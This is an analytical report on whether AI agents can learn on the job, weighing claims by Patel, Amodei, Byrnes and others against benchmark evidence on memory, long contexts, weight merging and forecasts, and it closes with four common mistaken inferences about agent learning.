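Large groups of agents can organise themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during an OpenAI evaluation. Pathways AI presents this as an example of coordination without a single leader.

TerraLingua, another study that Kozobarich describes, looked at something closer to culture by placing agents in a simulated world where they could leave written artifacts for others to find. Information lasted longer and stayed more consistent from one agent to the next when later agents read, changed and combined these artifacts. Artifacts that later agents ignored added little to the group's memory. Knowledge therefore passed between agents, but this does not show that they became more skilled. Encouraging agents to be more creative led them to produce more artifacts, but they spent less effort on navigating and gathering resources,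 and their society became less stable.

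## Judging claims that go beyond the results

Much of the public argument about learning agents concerns what they will soon be able to do. A forecast can be reasonable even if parts of it are untested, but it helps to know which parts the evidence supports.

### A bottleneck or a temporary gap

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and picking out clips, and he rated them 5 out of 10. Unlike the models, his human editors kept noticing small things and improving. He compared prompting a model to teaching saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next. He argued that no instructions would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. That November, OpenAI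 co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The saxophone comparison suits some skills better than others. In the Continual-ARC puzzles, a saved program often let an agent solve a familiar kind of puzzle on the first attempt. Patel says instructions can't do this for a musician, but the rules of those puzzles fit in a short program. Pathways AI cites research on tacit knowledge, which generally finds that even careful interviews with experts fail to put most of this knowledge into text. A feel for which clip an audience will like may be tacit knowledge too.

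Others doubt that learning is what holds agents back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that a hundred hours is very little compared with the work that could go into such tools. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks finetuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably fix the problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that the main obstacle to most useful tasks is something else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory. If he is right, success in programming is weak evidence about jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge.

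Patel's argument had changed by June 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he left open whether enough training would let a model learn a whole job within one long session. Even then, he argued, the lessons would be "ephemeral and wasted" unless they got back into the weights. He estimated that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and said that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. This claim about waste could be true even if agents with good notes did their jobs perfectly well.

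### Easier than it seems

Amodei took the opposite view in a Big Technology Podcast interview released on 30 July 2025. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and that scale plus a slightly different way of thinking would solve it. He did not say what the evidence was. Transformer quotes the remark without the "maybe" and dates it to August. Amodei also argued that the problem might not matter much, because ten million Nobel prize winners who could never read a new textbook would still make many discoveries in biology.

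Greenblatt is optimistic for a more specific reason. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, models do this less well because they misjudge their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking.

Forgetting may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes recent findings that knowledge of earlier tasks often survives inside a network that seems to have lost it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he is describing ideas behind his own method on an investment firm's website.

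Experiments support part of this claim. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model on three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Neither result shows that a frontier model could be updated hundreds of times from real work and keep its older abilities.

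### Fitting the job into the context

Amodei also suggested that longer context windows could meet much of the need for continual learning. He said that nothing prevents a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that large windows, good search and capable models might be enough without any change to the weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

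The 70-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned earlier needs 84 gigabytes of memory for 128,000 tokens. If memory use grows in proportion, a lifetime of a hundred million words, or about 133 million tokens, would take nearly 90 terabytes for each user. Newer designs can store text more compactly, and Amodei calls the remaining difficulties engineering problems. Patel overlooked models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a two-million-token window, when he objected that windows had stayed in the same range for about two years after reaching 128,000 tokens. His other objection, that models get worse at using a long context well before it is full, is much better supported. Amodei suggests this may happen because developers train models on shorter texts than they later let users enter, which more training could fix.

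The published tests cover far less than six months of work. A plain history worked well for agents on a few dozen similar tasks, but almost all the benefit disappeared when the Meta study mixed unrelated tasks. The agents in that study had only 100,000 tokens for the shared history, so it can't show what would happen with a window a thousand times larger.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen models

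Steven Byrnes makes a more fundamental objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Imitation learning trains a model to predict what someone else did, as most early training of language models does. Byrnes imagines a model that watches another network learn the video game Breakout, changing its weights throughout a million rounds of practice. The imitator's own weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary activations, which Byrnes thinks is impossible.

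In his main thought experiment, Byrnes imagines removing every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

1. To produce each token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it.
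2. Some ideas depend on others. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and that requires knowing what a matrix is.
3. If the weights contain none of these ideas, the model has to work through the whole chain within those layers.
4. It has to do so again for the next token, because its weights haven't changed.

In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, one critic replies that a model can write down what it has worked out. Its lowest layers can then process the explanation, so the reasoning can continue over thousands of tokens. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are only more textbook material and will be just as unintelligible to it. The critic responds that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself.

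The limit on layers is real, but Byrnes's conclusion also requires that no text, however well written, could convey a new concept quickly enough, and nobody has tested that. The Kalamang translations described earlier show that models can use an unfamiliar body of knowledge from a textbook in their context, though the models already knew what verbs and suffixes were.

Another commenter points to Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI that turns a document into a small set of additional weights almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as "real" continual learning. He also warns readers not to infer from his post that language models can't reach superintelligence.

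### Copies that pool their lessons

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, has argued that digital minds have an advantage over people because identical copies can share what each one learns. Patel makes the same point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he imagines billions of humanlike intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

Sharing notes is the easy way to do this, and it works, although one exchange of lessons found another system's notes about as useful as an agent's own. Merging weights is harder. The simplest method starts from the original weights w₀ and adds the average of the changes that n copies have made:

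merged weights = w₀ + (1/n) × sum of (wᵢ − w₀)

If ten copies work at ten bakeries and only one learns the mill's date format, averaging the copies shrinks that change to a tenth of its size. If two bakeries use opposite formats, the changes may cancel out. Pathways AI reports that averaging still often recovers much of the separate models' performance, and suggests repeatedly letting copies diverge and then merging them. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, concedes that merging may be harder than updating one user's copy but expects labs to solve it. A lab could also train one model on all the copies' records, which avoids averaging but brings back the problem of forgetting.

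The table breaks these claims into the steps they need.

| Claim | Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is the bottleneck | Agents improve little with experience | Shown in part: the top original system in Continual Learning Bench gained 25% of its headroom |
| | People improve more from the same experience | Not tested on these benchmarks |
| | This is the main reason agents can't do whole jobs | Not tested |
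| It is easier than it seems | Training can add skills with little forgetting | Shown in part, on small models |
| | It still works after hundreds of updates to a frontier model | Not tested in public |
| Long contexts are enough | Models improve from a history in their context | Shown for short runs of similar tasks |
| | They can use months of mixed work | Not tested |
| Frozen models can't learn open-endedly | Each token gets a fixed number of layers | Shown |
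| | Written notes can't make up for this | Not tested |
| Copies can pool their lessons | One agent's notes help another | Shown |
| | Merged weights keep what each copy learned | Shown in part |
| | Merging works repeatedly across many workplaces | Not tested |

### Whether to trust the trend

Past progress gives good support to people who expect these gaps to close quickly. Amodei recalled that scores on SWE-bench, a software repair test, rose from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in 18 months. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Reasoning also looked like a fundamental obstacle until reinforcement learning largely removed it. A low score today is therefore poor evidence that a problem will last. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, adds that AI systems may speed up AI research itself. He gave a 50% chance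 of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel gave the same chance by 2032.

SWE-bench and OSWorld measure what a model can do when it starts a task, not how much it improves with experience, so rising scores on them don't show a trend in learning. Patel also argues that models improve fastest where developers can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point and check each one automatically. A lawyer's agent gets one attempt at each trial and may wait a year for the verdict. Lists of obstacles that researchers have overcome also tend to leave out those that remain, such as catastrophic forgetting, which they have known about since 1989.

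The record gives good reason to expect higher scores on the new benchmarks of learning, since developers can practise on those too. It gives weaker support to forecasts about learning from rare and ambiguous feedback. Amodei himself estimated a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years.

### Extending the wiki's curve

Anthropic's wiki experiment shows how much an extrapolation depends on the choice of curve. Claude's score with the wiki alone rose from 13% after two sessions of work to 48% after 128. That is six doublings, so

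gain per doubling = (48 − 13) / 6 ≈ 5.8 points

At this rate, the score would gain the remaining 52 points in another 8.9 doublings, reaching 100% at about 60,000 sessions. Other curves fit the same two scores equally well. In the S-shaped curve below, each doubling multiplies the odds of meeting a criterion by 1.35. In the last column, each doubling closes a fifth of the gap to 61%, the best score Claude reached with both the wiki and search.

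| Sessions | Straight line (%) | S-shaped curve (%) | Levelling off at 61% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 256 | 54 | 56 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 66 | 70 | 54 |
| 60,000 | 100 | 93 | 59 |

Doubling the number of sessions again would not show which curve is right. With 25 questions, the standard error could be as high as 10 points, and the three predictions for 256 sessions are only five points apart. Researchers would need many more questions as well as more sessions.

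There is also reason to expect improvement to slow once the agents have read the whole archive. If they read a million tokens of new files per session, they would finish after 420 sessions, less than two doublings past the end of the experiment. Any later gains would have to come from organising the material better or correcting mistakes, which might not raise the score as fast as reading new files.

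The choice of score matters just as much. With search available, Claude's score rose from 54% to 61%. If that rise took the same six doublings, a straight-line projection would reach 100% only after more than a trillion sessions.

### Forecasts with dates

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the *No Priors* podcast. By December 2026, nobody had published evidence of a frontier model that keeps updating its weights from public use without losing older skills. Anthropic's November experiments stored what agents learned in files. In August, Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning "actually works".

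On the published evidence, the prediction failed. Agents in the Continual-ARC tests saved little until researchers told them what to store, which is hard to call a solution. Douglas could still reply that notes and offline review are satisfying enough, since he set no threshold. A lab may also have unpublished results.

Patel's forecast for the same year was more accurate. In December 2025, he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as real progress. He expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years. Labs did release memory products that make some progress, although Anthropic calls its review process "dreaming" rather than continual learning. It is too early to judge the rest of his forecast.

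In early 2026, Amodei saw "a good chance" of solving the problem within one or two years, or by early 2028 at the latest. He gave no probability, so a failure would count only a little against his forecast. Patel and Kokotajlo did give probabilities, but a single outcome can't show that a 50% forecast was wrong.

### What would settle the disagreements

Patel has proposed testing whether an AI video editor understands his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. When he described a version of this test to Amodei, Amodei guessed that AI would pass in one to three years. To make the test fair, Patel could rate edits without knowing whether they came from the agent after six months of work, a new copy of the agent, or a person with six months' experience. If the experienced agent beat the new copy and matched the person, it would have learned the job by Patel's standard, wherever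 it kept the lessons. His later argument about waste would also require evidence that lessons from one workplace improved the model's work at others.

Byrnes says the linear algebra experiment would definitely fail, so a success would be strong evidence against his view. The experiment would be expensive because it requires training a capable model from scratch on carefully filtered data. He also suggests a cheaper test, in which researchers would train an imitator only on the early part of another network's learning, before that network reaches its best score. If the imitator kept improving past anything it had seen, it would have acquired the ability to learn as well as the moves. A commenter believed that one published experiment had already shown this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes pointed out that the imitator had probably seen the other network's later, better play.

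Claims about long contexts should be tested by comparing a model that has its full work history in context with the same model trained on that history. The two should be compared at equal cost and on later work. Claims that agents learn faster by pooling experience should be tested with the same total experience for the group and the single agent. For example, ten copies of a model could do 100 jobs each in parallel and then be merged, while one copy did all 1,000. If the merged model did as well on new jobs as the single copy, the group would have learned as much in about a tenth of the time.

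### Four mistaken inferences

Some claims go wrong because they treat a quantity that is easy to count as evidence of learning.

- Tokens read are not knowledge. Even the largest Stainless wiki served Claude slightly worse by itself than an ordinary search did, so a claim that agents have "absorbed" an archive should come with their scores on questions about it.

- Hours of running are not learning. A 30-hour run shows only that the agent and its harness kept going, unless the developer also tested the agent along the way against a copy without its memory.

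- The number of agents is not the number of independent discoveries. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n agents' estimates is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10.

- A developer's demonstration is not a replicated result. Suppose a method has no effect, and each test of it has a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck. A developer who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of finding at least one gain to publish. A reader should ask how many runs there were, and whether another team got the same result on tasks of its own.
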